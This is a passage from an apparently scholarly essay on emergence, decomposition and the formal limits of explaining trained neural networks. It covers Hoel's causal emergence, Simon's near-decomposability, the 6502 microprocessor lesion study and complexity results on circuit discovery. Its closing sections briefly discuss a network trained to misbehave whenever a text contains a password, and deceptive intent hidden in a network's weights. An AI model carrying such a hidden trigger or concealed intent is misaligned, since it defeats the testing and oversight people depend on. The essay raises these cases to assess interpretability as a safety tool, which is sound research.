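The flow that Watson and colleagues constructed is harder to predict than a chaotic one. In a chaotic flow, small errors in the starting values grow, but measuring those values more accurately allows a longer prediction. In their flow, no general method can find the end point, even given perfect knowledge of the starting interactions, although the sequence of steps is completely determined. Coarse-graining therefore does not always discard the details that make a system hard to predict. Here, small differences in the interactions encode different inputs to the machine, and these can still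 matter at arbitrarily large scales.

### Hoel's measure of causal emergence

In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, argued that a coarse-grained description can not only leave out irrelevant detail but also contain more information about causes than the complete description of the parts. They called this causal emergence.

Their measure is effective information. One sets a system to each of its possible states with equal probability, lets it take one step, and calculates how much information the starting state gives about the next state. In symbols, this is

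EI = H(next) − H(next | start),

where H(next) is the uncertainty about the next state in bits, and H(next | start) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the starting state.

Suppose a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3, it moves to one of those three at random. From state 4, it stays where it is. If all four starting states are equally likely, so are all four next states, so H(next) = 2 bits. If the system starts in state 4, its next state is certain, so the remaining uncertainty is 0 bits. If it starts in any other state, three next states are equally likely, so the remaining uncertainty is log₂3, or about 1.58 bits. The average uncertainty is ¾ × 1.58, or about 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

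We can now merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A, and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If A and B are equally likely at the start, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing the starting state removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, more than before.

Hoel compares higher-level description to error correction. A sender can avoid errors on a noisy line by using only signals that the receiver will not confuse. Similarly, merging states that have the same probability of leading to each outcome leaves only differences that have reliable effects.

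### Aaronson's objection

In his 2017 blog post *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, Aaronson traced the gain to a change in the starting probabilities. In his example, states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. This gives 0.54 bits for the eight states and 1 bit once the first seven are merged. The second calculation uses a probability of 1/2 for the merged state, but that probability is 7/8 if the eight original states are equally likely, so the two calculations describe different experiments.

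The table applies his point to the four-state system. Each row uses the same starting probabilities at both levels.

| Starting probabilities | Information, four states | Information, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 for each of the four states | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6 for each of states 1 to 3, and 1/2 for state 4 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two levels have equal values in both rows. Hoel's comparison takes 0.81 and 1 from different rows. If the probabilities match, the detailed description is always at least as informative as the merged one, because anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the merged state.

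Hoel argues in defence that effective information measures how a system responds to intervention, not how it behaves when left alone. An experimenter who can set the system to A or B would try each equally often. The paper that Aaronson criticised adds that nature might also supply starting states with equal probabilities. Aaronson replies that nature might just as well supply them with many other probabilities. He published a five-page response from Hoel and stood by his objection.

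Another reason to doubt that equal probabilities reveal the system's own causal structure is that they depend on how finely someone divides its states. Suppose that state 4 turns out to consist of three states that change into one another at random. The system now has six states, and with equal probabilities its effective information is log₂6 − log₂3 = 1 bit. The causal emergence has disappeared, although A and B behave exactly as before. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee made a related criticism in 2022, tracing the problems in Hoel's account to its averaging steps and to a uniform distribution unrelated to the system under study.

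### The debate since 2025

Hoel's revised theory, *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), treats the levels of a system as slices of one larger object and calculates what each contributes to the system's causal workings. Hoel now says that reducing a system to its smallest scale is possible but can lose information about causation. Later that year, he and Abel Jansma extended the theory to all the ways of coarse-graining a system, and classified systems by whether most of the causal contribution comes from high levels, low levels or many levels at once. Jiang Zhang and colleagues instead look for causal emergence in how close a system's dynamics are to being reversible, which does not require choosing a coarse-graining first.

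Hoel's revised theory builds on how sufficient and how necessary causes are for their effects. In an earlier paper, Renzo Comolatti and Hoel found causal emergence under many different measures of causation, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of one formula. But necessity raises Aaronson's question again, because it depends on what would have happened without the cause. In the four-state system, the probability that the next state would fall in A if the system had not started in state 1 depends on how the other three starting states are weighted. It is 2/3 if they are equally likely, and 2/5 if state 4 is three times as likely as state 2 or state 3, as in the second row of the table. The system's rules do not determine which weights to use.

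Aaronson doesn't deny that higher-level causes exist, but he rejects the idea that they are a problem for reductionism. For example, he scratches his nose because it itches, and a physicist who believes that particles determine everything the nose does can agree with that explanation.

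## When taking a system apart works and when it fails

Even if an animal's particles determine everything it does, a researcher still has to decide which groups of particles to treat as parts. Decomposition can fail even in a small, finite system with known laws, because the parts affect one another too strongly or because the researcher chose the wrong parts. These failures do not depend on Gödel's or Turing's theorems.

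### Four rooms

*The architecture of complexity* (1962), by the economist and early AI researcher Herbert Simon, gives the standard account of when decomposition works. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact much more strongly within groups than between groups. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly well insulated rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. After a few hours the cubicles in each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may take days to reach the same temperature as each other.

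Four rooms in two pairs are enough to show how this works. Heat flows between two rooms at a rate equal to their coupling times the difference in their temperatures. The coupling is 1 within each pair, and 0.01 between every two rooms in different pairs. The temperature of room 1 therefore changes at the rate

dT₁/dt = (T₂ − T₁) + 0.01(T₃ − T₁) + 0.01(T₄ − T₁).

Subtracting the corresponding equation for room 2 removes T₃ and T₄:

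d(T₁ − T₂)/dt = −2.02(T₁ − T₂).

If A is the average temperature of rooms 1 and 2, and B is the average of rooms 3 and 4, then

d(A − B)/dt = −0.04(A − B).

Differences within a pair therefore shrink about fifty times as fast as the difference between the pairs. With time in hours, four rooms that start at 30, 20, 10 and 0 degrees develop like this:

| Hours | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
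| 0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 25.3 | 23.9 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 24.1 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 13.6 | 13.6 |

Someone who ignored rooms 3 and 4 would predict 25.7 and 24.3 degrees for the first two rooms after an hour, and be wrong by only 0.4 degrees. After fifty hours the same method would be wrong by almost nine degrees, but by then the details of the other pair no longer matter, and one thermometer per pair is enough. Simon stated the general result that each group behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

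If all the couplings are 1, both rates are 4 and the separation between them disappears. Room 1 falls to 15.3 degrees within an hour, ten degrees below the prediction for an isolated pair. Studying a pair on its own no longer gives a good answer over any period. The system is still simple, however, because every room approaches the building's average temperature at the same rate, so that average is all we need to know about the other three rooms.

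Whether a system can be decomposed also depends on what one counts as a part. With either set of couplings, T₁ − T₂, T₃ − T₄ and A − B change without affecting one another, so the decomposition is exact if these quantities are the parts. Equations in which effects add up often allow such a choice, but most others do not. For McKenzie, a key step in understanding emergent properties is finding an intermediate scale at which new, weakly interacting entities appear.

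### Why nature might be nearly decomposable

Simon admitted that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thought many natural ones are. By his figures, the covalent bonds that hold atoms together in a molecule have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for the hydrogen bonds that can link molecules to each other. Chemists can therefore treat molecules as units for many purposes.

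Simon's explanation was that complex systems form much faster if they can be assembled from stable smaller ones. He compared this to opening a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Blind trial and error would take about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500, because the burglar can solve one dial at a time. Simon thought stable intermediate forms speed up evolution in the same way.

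He also considered a less encouraging explanation, that systems without this structure may largely escape our notice because we cannot understand them. He left open how much of the pattern is in nature and how much comes from what scientists manage to study.

In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, Paul Cilliers called the assumption of near-decomposability "a little optimistic". Real systems have connections that cut across the hierarchy, and these are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict. *Simon on complexity* (2013) similarly argues that chaos makes it doubtful that one can separate the influences of connected subsystems.

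Chaos limits Simon's claim about the long run. Suppose that ignoring a weak link causes an error of 0.01 degrees and that the error doubles every hour. After ten hours it is about 10 degrees, and knowing the average state of the other subsystem may not reduce it. The short-run claim still holds, but it may apply only for a very short time. A more basic difficulty is that a link carrying very little energy can have a large effect. If a thermostat in room 3 controls a heater in room 1, the signal in the wire carries far less energy than the heat flowing through the walls, but anyone who ignores the signal will badly mispredict room 1's temperature.

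### When the whole is a mere sum

The philosopher William Wimsatt called a property of a whole aggregative if it doesn't depend on how the parts are arranged. In *Aggregativity* (1997), he analysed emergence as the failure of this condition. He pointed out that most scientists call a property emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised, which is compatible with explaining it by the parts and their organisation. This is a much weaker notion than strong emergence.

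An aggregative property has to meet four conditions:

1. It stays the same if someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for equivalent ones.
2. Adding or removing parts changes its amount but not its kind.
3. It stays the same if someone divides the system up differently and puts it back together.
4. The parts do not help or hinder one another in producing it.

The mass of a pile of bricks passes all four tests. Rearranging the pile doesn't change its mass, adding a brick adds that brick's mass, weighing the bricks singly or in groups gives the same total, and no brick makes another heavier. Even mass is only approximately aggregative, since a helium nucleus is almost one percent lighter than its separate protons and neutrons. According to Wimsatt, the other known aggregative properties are also conserved physical quantities.

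The gain of an amplifier, the factor by which it multiplies a signal, is a less obvious case. Three ideal amplifiers with gains of 2, 3 and 5, connected in a row, have a total gain of 30 in any order. Adding a fourth multiplies the total by its gain, and treating the first two as a single amplifier with a gain of 6 doesn't change the total. Although gains multiply rather than add, Wimsatt allows that multiplication can count as aggregation in a suitable context. The total gain therefore counts as an aggregate of the individual gains, provided each amplifier behaves the same way whatever its neighbours do.

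Real amplifiers have a maximum output. Suppose amplifier P has a gain of 10 and a limit of 5 volts, and Q has a gain of 2 and a limit of 20 volts. For an input of 0.1 volts, connecting them in either order gives 2 volts. For an input of 1 volt, P followed by Q gives 10 volts, because P's output stops at 5 and Q doubles it. Q followed by P gives only 5 volts, because Q outputs 2 volts and P reaches its limit before it can multiply that by 10. The order matters for this larger input, so the gain is no longer aggregative. Wimsatt warns that scientists often mistake an approximation that holds in a narrow range for a fact about the whole system.

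Feedback makes organisation matter even more. If an amplifier with a gain of 1,000 has a tenth of its output subtracted from its input, the gain of the whole circuit is 1,000/(1 + 100), or about 9.90. Doubling the amplifier's gain raises the circuit's gain only to about 9.95, because the circuit's gain depends almost entirely on the feedback connection. An engineer can still derive the circuit's gain in one line from the parts and how they are connected, so a property that is not aggregative can be easy to explain by decomposition.

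Wimsatt's conditions also help identify a system's parts, because a property can meet them when the system is divided one way and fail them when it is divided another way. He built on the biologist Richard Levins's distinction between composed and evolved systems. In a composed system, such as an electronic circuit, one can learn all about the parts by studying them in isolation, although the behaviour of the whole depends on their arrangement. In an evolved system, the parts have developed together, and it may be hard even to decide what they are.

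### Parity

A system can have obvious parts and a very short explanation, and still give nothing away to someone who studies only some of its parts. Suppose a device receives ten bits, each from a fair coin toss, and outputs their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Someone who knows nine of the bits still has no idea what the output will be. The tenth bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and one value makes the total odd while the other makes it even. The same is true of any smaller selection. If S is any set of inputs short of all ten, then

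I(S; output) = 0,

where I is the information in bits that the inputs in S provide about the output. All ten inputs together provide 1 bit, which settles it.

A researcher who looked for correlations between the output and single inputs, or groups of up to nine, would therefore find none. Averaging doesn't help either, because the proportion of 1s can be close to one half whether their number is odd or even. But the device is easy to explain as a sequence of steps that starts with 0 and switches between 0 and 1 at every input that is 1. Nine exclusive-or gates in a row can do this. Decomposition works when it divides the calculation into steps, but not when it tries to attribute a share of the output to each input.

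The result depends on the coins being fair. If each bit is 1 only a tenth of the time, someone who knows nine bits can guess that the last is 0 and predict the output correctly 90% of the time. The result also applies only to observation. An experimenter who changes any one input while holding the others fixed will always see the output change. Parity and its reverse are the only functions that behave this way, so intervening can succeed here even though correlations reveal nothing.

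### How scientists revise a failed decomposition

Scientists usually start without knowing how a system's parts are connected. *Discovering Complexity* (1993), by the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, uses cases from the history of biology and psychology to describe how they investigate it. Researchers first decide which system is responsible for a phenomenon. They then divide its activity into simpler activities and try to localise each one, which means finding the physical part that performs it. In dividing and localising, they assume that the system is at least nearly decomposable. Bechtel and Richardson regarded this as a working assumption that may prove false, and thought that researchers can learn from its failures.

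One of their cases is fermentation, in which yeast turns sugar into alcohol. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast could do this without any living cells, and he attributed the whole process to a single enzyme, "zymase". This is the simplest kind of localisation, which assigns a phenomenon to a single part. Biochemists then discovered that fermentation is a series of reactions involving different enzymes, so they replaced the single part in the explanation with several.

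A one-way production line did not fit the evidence either. Early reactions in the series use up ATP, a molecule that carries energy, and later reactions produce it. A reaction in the middle needs NAD⁺, a molecule that the last reaction regenerates. If the last reaction stops, the middle one soon stops too, although its enzyme is undamaged. Biochemists kept the individual reactions as parts but had to change their account of how they connect. Bechtel and Richardson thought that the more such interactions dominate, the more an explanation has to rely on organisation and the less on what each part does alone.

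Localisation is easiest if each function belongs to exactly one structure. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) describes this one-to-one match as an assumption behind attempts to reverse-engineer the brain. The match fails in cells, where ATP takes part in a huge number of processes. It also often fails in computers, where a single adding circuit may serve every program the machine runs. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, nevertheless recommend functional decomposition, localisation and systematic experiments for trained neural networks.

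### Neuroscience on a microchip

Nobody knows the correct way to decompose the brain, so it is hard to check whether a proposed decomposition is right. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied neuroscience methods to a system that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502. This 1975 processor powered early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. A separate team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how all its 3,510 transistors are connected. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run the original games.

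Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They simulated only the start of each game, without a player. Any course on computer architecture teaches the correct explanation of how such a chip works. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. The combining happens in an arithmetic unit, which contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

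In their main experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games still started. This resembles a lesion study, in which neuroscientists test what an animal can no longer do after part of its brain is damaged. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were necessary for some games but not others. Disabling some of these stopped only Donkey Kong, and a neuroscientist might be tempted to call them Donkey Kong transistors.

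That would be a mistake, because a transistor in an adder helps to add numbers, whatever the numbers are for. It may be indispensable for just one game because that game's opening instructions happen to use it in a way that the other games' instructions do not, and a fourth game might need it as well. The lesion results are correct about cause and effect, but they match the wrong parts with the wrong functions. Single transistors are too small to perform a function such as addition, and "running Donkey Kong" is not a function of any component. Jonas and Kording thought that lesions would have been more informative if they had made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation. They also warned that even a correct map of which larger circuit does what is only a first step, because it does not explain how each circuit works.

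Other methods gave similarly misleading results. The activity of five transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none of them was directly involved in setting it. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip stores results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

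Most pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly for a group of 64. Parity shows how this can happen. If two bits are random and a third is their exclusive-or, every pair of bits is independent, but any two bits determine the third.

Some findings were right. Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals revealed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory, but these are minor facts about how the chip processes information.

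Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram of the chip and a record of what every part did, which is the kind of data many neuroscientists hope for. The parts determined the chip's behaviour, and an algorithm could compute it, at least for the opening of each game. But Jonas and Kording's methods did not produce a description short enough to understand. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) makes such a description a condition of success. It defines reverse engineering as faithful summarisation, so storing a simulation of the entire system does not count.

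### Whether the test was fair

The results divided neuroscientists. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) reported that some attendees at an early presentation accused Jonas of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that a processor can run many programs without changing its hardware, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware", since learning changes the connections between cells. He also noted that brains have much redundancy and evolved rather than being designed by a small team.

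The point about software is a good objection to the lesion experiment. The three games differ in their programs, which are stored outside the processor, so no experiment on single transistors could have located those differences in the chip. A brain stores what it has learned in its own connections, so damage that affects only one skill may reveal something about which part of the brain that skill depends on. The objection is weaker against the misleading rhythms and correlations, because finding them did not depend on looking for a game inside the chip.

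Redundancy makes lesions harder to interpret. If either of two circuits can do a job, removing one at a time has no effect, and both seem unnecessary. Finding such backups requires removing parts in combination, and the 3,510 transistors in the chip Jonas and Kording studied already form more than six million pairs. They accepted that brains and processors differ greatly, but argued that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has only one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time, and allows any experiment one can think of.

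Evolution can also produce circuits with no clear parts. In 1996 the engineer Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure a chip to tell two tones apart. Some cells in the resulting circuit had no wired route to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them at a constant value. They apparently influenced their neighbours through physical effects that a designer would have excluded, so a wiring diagram would have omitted some of the interactions that mattered.

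The most constructive reply comes from Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, who argue in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) that neuroscientists should first break a behaviour down into its component processes, through careful experiments on the behaviour itself, and in most cases only then look for the neurons that carry them out. They argue that the neurons alone are a poor guide because different patterns of activity can produce the same behaviour, and the same circuit can contribute to different behaviours. Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in the roundworm *C. elegans*, but they still don't fully understand how these produce its behaviour.

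Krakauer and colleagues illustrate the danger with mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual do so. Some researchers concluded that these neurons enable the monkey to understand the other's intention. But the experiments had not independently tested whether the monkey understood anything, so this function was only the researchers' interpretation of the results.

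This advice would have helped with the chip only if the behaviour studied was well chosen. A careful study of Donkey Kong would reveal rules about barrels and ladders, but these belong to the program rather than to particular circuits in the processor. To discover the adder, a researcher would have to give the chip different pairs of numbers and observe the sums. Jonas and Kording similarly call for tasks that isolate one kind of computation, though they add that such tasks are extremely difficult or impossible to devise for a brain. They also think it might be possible to find an adder by looking for one, given a good understanding of binary numbers and control over the inputs and outputs of a region of the chip.

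*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise concludes that what was missing was a prior theory of which structures perform which computations, not more data. Such a theory exists for the 6502 because engineers designed the chip as a hierarchy of modules. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether such a hierarchy can describe the brain.

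## What formal limits say about explaining trained neural networks

Nobody designs the internal organisation of a trained neural network, so a researcher who wants to explain one starts out more like a neuroscientist than like the engineers who built the 6502 microprocessor. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. In a common type, each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights, which may number in the billions, until the network does well on a set of examples. Mechanistic interpretability research aims to explain a network's behaviour by its internal components and how they causally interact. Some writers have argued that a full explanation of this kind is impossible in principle.

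### Bounded networks and unbounded loops

A language model takes a text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. Computers store the weights with finite precision, so a fixed network with a limit on the length of its input computes a finite table. One algorithm can therefore determine, for every such network, whether some text makes it rank a given token first, by trying every text within the limit. The answer is also provable, even in a theory as weak as Robinson arithmetic, because the record of those runs would serve as a proof.

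No computer could ever carry out 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ runs. As on the 10-by-10 Life board, the obstacle is feasibility, and Gödel's and Turing's theorems do not apply.

Formal limits can apply when a program runs the network in a loop and lets it read from and write to external memory. Neurons can act as logic gates, just as gliders and spins can. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a neuron that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 1 only when both are 1, and subtracting its output from 1 gives a NAND gate. A network can therefore serve as the finite control unit of a universal Turing machine. At each step, the program gives the network the current state and the symbol under the machine's head, and the network outputs the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move.

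With unlimited memory, the combination is a universal system, although the network still computes only a finite table. No algorithm can decide for every initial content of the memory whether the loop ever stops, and Rice's theorem extends this to other questions about the class of such systems. It is still possible to prove things about particular systems in the class. If the program ends the loop after 10,000 steps, the system always halts. If the program deletes a certain word from everything the network writes before passing it on, the system never outputs that word, whatever the weights are. Real memory is finite, so questions about real systems of this kind are also decidable in principle, though the number of possible states is far larger still.

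### Finding a circuit

For bounded networks, the relevant theorems are about computational complexity. Researchers often try to explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a subset of the neurons and their connections that is responsible for it. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that it is NP-hard to tell whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network. This is true both when the circuit has to match the network on one given input and when it has to match on all possible inputs.

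One of their proofs turns a known hard problem into a question about a network. The problem is to find out whether a group of people includes k who are all friends with one another. The network has an input neuron, a neuron for each person, a neuron for each friendship and an output neuron. With suitable weights, a friendship neuron is active only if both friends' neurons are, and the output neuron is active only if at least k(k − 1)/2 friendship neurons are. For k = 3, a circuit that keeps the output active needs at least three friendship neurons. If the circuit can have only eight neurons, including the input and output, that leaves room for at most three people, who can supply three friendships only if they are all friends. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find groups of mutual friends quickly, which nobody knows how to do in general.

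*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extended the analysis to many other questions. The table gives some of the results. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the network. A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and every "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. coNP-complete problems are the counterpart for "no" answers. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than either.

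| Question | For one given input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Do some u or fewer neurons suffice for the output? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing u or fewer neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k or fewer neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete, but fast if the set is small | coNP-hard, but fast if the set and the number of input neurons are small |
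| Which circuit works, but fails without one known neuron? | fast | unknown |

The difference between the columns in the top row matters for interpretability. Researchers can check a proposed circuit for one input with a single run, but to check a circuit for all inputs, they have to rule out a disagreement anywhere in the table of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on the test data but not elsewhere. The difference also affects which tools might help. Researchers could translate the one-input question into a logical formula and use a program that solves such formulas. These programs often do well on NP-complete problems in practice.

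Small circuits are hard to find even in shallow networks, and no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the smallest size in every case. These results assume unproven conjectures that most researchers believe, such as that P and NP are different.

The last question in the table is easy because it requires much less. Suppose a network has a million neurons and an empty circuit fails. We can list the neurons in any order and test the circuit that contains the first 500,000. If it works, we test the first 250,000, and otherwise the first 750,000. If we keep halving the range, about twenty tests are enough to find a number n such that the first n neurons work but the first n − 1 do not. Neuron n is then indispensable to that circuit, but the circuit may also contain hundreds of thousands of neurons it doesn't need.

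Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automated method, which goes through a network's components one at a time and removes each one that has little effect, is suited to finding circuits of this less demanding kind, not the smallest ones. They conclude that hardness "should not paralyze" interpretability research, because researchers can ask more modest questions or use special features of the networks they study. They are less hopeful that trained networks have a structure that makes the hard questions easy, and think the evidence so far is against it.

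### Several circuits for one behaviour

A small circuit may not be the only one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six components whose outputs are combined by exclusive-or:

- v₁ outputs x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ ⊕ x₂.
- v₆ outputs x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0.

The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do the two copies of x₁ ⊕ x₂, so the whole network outputs x₂. The component v₁ alone also outputs x₂, and so does the pair v₂ and v₄, since x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂. These two circuits match the network on every input and neither contains a superfluous component, but they share no components.

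The set of v₁, v₂ and v₃ also works, but removing any one of them makes it fail. Someone who removes components one at a time could therefore stop there, without noticing that removing v₂ and v₃ together does no harm.

None of these circuits fully describes what the network does, which is to compute several things that cancel out. A researcher can predict the output from v₁ alone, but needs the other components as well to predict what will happen if v₃ breaks. So even if the smallest circuit were easy to find, finding it would answer only one of the questions people ask about a network's parts.

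### The argument from expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues for a much stronger limit. An expert system is a program that follows if–then rules, which engineers in the 1980s typically wrote down after interviewing human experts. In outline, the argument is this:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a large language model.
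2. A full explanation would be a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So no such set of rules covers everything the model can do.
6. The abilities that make the model valuable are the ones that the rules leave out.

The argument depends on what "expert system" means in steps 3 and 4. The expert systems people built were weaker than today's language models, but step 3 requires the term to cover every possible set of readable rules, including sets that nobody has written. The failure of the old systems is evidence that experts cannot state all they know in an interview. Researchers studying a trained network can read and change its weights, so that failure is not evidence about what they could find.

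A language model's weights, together with the instructions for multiplying and adding them, are already a set of exact rules. People can't read these rules in any useful sense, so "human-readable" has to exclude them. The history of expert systems doesn't show how long a set of rules can be before it stops being readable, because that is a question about understanding.

Step 6 would not follow even if step 5 were true. If some of a model's behaviour cannot be described by any readable set of rules, the rest may still be valuable. For example, adding up an invoice correctly is useful, and the rules of addition are easy to read.

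Cheng also explains the limit by saying that language and logic are discrete while a network is continuous, so a description in words always loses something. But mathematicians describe continuous shapes exactly with a few symbols, as in x² + y² = 1 for a circle. The network also runs on a digital computer, which represents every number with finitely many bits.

### Gödel's theorem and self-explanation

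Cheng also rejects the idea that a language model could explain itself, arguing that by Gödel's theorem a sufficiently complex formal system "cannot fully describe itself from within". This misstates the theorem, whose proof works only because such a system can describe its own formulas and proofs in arithmetic. Programs can also refer to their own text, by Kleene's recursion theorem.

A bounded language model is not a formal system with theorems. If someone uses a model to write proofs in such a system, Gödel's theorem limits what those proofs can establish. But whether certain neurons detect commas, for example, is a question about a finite object, and Gödel's theorem does not make it unprovable.

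There are ordinary reasons to doubt a model's account of itself. The model may have learned to produce plausible explanations instead of true ones, and it does not normally receive its own weights as input. Researchers can test its account by experiment, as they would any other explanation.

Cheng objects that if a larger system explained the model instead, someone would have to explain the larger system. This objection overlooks the difference between finding an explanation and checking it. A simple program can run a proposed circuit on a given input and compare its output with the model's, or check each line of a formal proof, regardless of how the circuit or proof was found. The regress stops at the checker, which can be small enough for people to understand completely. This works only for explanations precise enough for a program to check, and many explanations in ordinary language are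 not.

Cheng argues only against interpretability research that pursues a complete explanation, and grants that local and approximate explanations are valuable for science and safety.

### The argument from irreducibility

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay posted online in 2022, uses computational irreducibility instead of Gödel's theorem. It argues as follows:

1. Ecosystems and brains are computationally irreducible, so no simplified model can predict them in detail.
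2. A very capable AI system that interacts with its environment will plausibly be irreducible for the same reasons.
3. The most efficient way to predict what it will do is therefore to run it in exactly that environment.
4. So studying its internal details is unlikely to yield reliable predictions in the time available.

According to the essay, coarse-grained models can make robust predictions, but these are likely to be limited in scope. The essay cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from the bottom up, as a warning and attributes its failure to irreducibility.

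Nobody has proved that ecosystems are irreducible, let alone that future AI systems will be, and such proofs are rare even for cellular automata. The evidence from the Human Brain Project is also weak. The essay quotes a critic who called the simulation "radically premature", and commenters on the essay suggested that poor management and excessive ambition could explain the project's failure equally well. They also pointed out that networks are much easier to experiment on than brains, because researchers can read every weight, copy the network and repeat any intervention exactly.

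Even if step 2 is true, step 4 doesn't follow, because irreducibility concerns how fast one can predict a process in full detail, and interpretability researchers usually want to know something less detailed. One commenter noted that nobody can predict the chess moves of the program AlphaZero without running it or something like it, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will beat them. Another objected that the argument would also apply to people, yet we make many useful predictions about them from their goals and habits.

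Interpretability could also establish facts that running the system cannot. Running a model on one text shows what it does with that text, but a safety researcher may want to know whether any text would make it do something dangerous. The proof that Rule 110 never produces 01010 settles a similar question for every starting row and every later step, which no number of simulations could do.

The essayist replied that a trait such as deceptive intent is probably spread across fine details of the network, and so would be hard to detect. This may be true, but it is a conjecture about how networks store such traits and does not follow from irreducibility. As another commenter wrote, treating reducibility as all or nothing obscures the fact that some systems are merely harder to predict than others.

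Remmelt's *Why mechanistic interpretability does not and cannot contribute to long-term AGI safety* (2022) lists fourteen reasons for pessimism, including irreducibility, chaos and the limits of measurement. Most of them concern the world around the network. A network's effects depend on the people and machines that act on its outputs, and these effects can feed back into its later inputs and training. Remmelt is right that a complete explanation of the network would not predict all this, just as a complete explanation of a car engine would not predict traffic. This is a reason to study more than the network, but it doesn't make the network itself harder to explain.

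### Explanations simpler than the model

An argument from Kolmogorov complexity seems to set a firmer limit. Cheng cites a theorem from a 2025 paper, *The Limits of AI Explainability*, that any explanation significantly simpler than the model it explains must fail on some inputs.

Let f be the function that a model computes, and let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes f. Treat an explanation as a program g that predicts the model's outputs. If g is shorter than K(f), it cannot compute f, so g and f differ on at least one input.

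This is correct, but the size of the weight file is only an upper bound on K(f). A network with a billion weights may have learned only to tell whether the number of commas in a text is odd, in which case a very short program reproduces it perfectly.

The argument also does not establish how often the explanation fails. Suppose the comma network gives the wrong answer for 100 randomly chosen texts of 1,000 tokens. Identifying one of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts takes about 16,600 bits, so a program that reproduces the network exactly needs about 1.66 million bits for the exceptions alone. The explanation "It checks whether the number of commas is odd" is thousands of times shorter and is wrong about only those 100 texts.

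The few exceptions could still be the ones that matter. Someone might have trained the network to misbehave on particular texts, and ordinary testing would almost certainly miss them. But if the network misbehaves whenever a text contains a certain password, the explanation needs only a few more words: "unless the text contains the password." Complexity rules out a short description only when the exceptions have no pattern, though exceptions with a pattern can still be hard to find.

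The key premise is therefore that an explanation must reproduce every output. But an explanation of why a network never outputs a certain word doesn't have to predict the words it does output, so it can be much simpler than the model without being wrong.

### Short proofs from mechanisms

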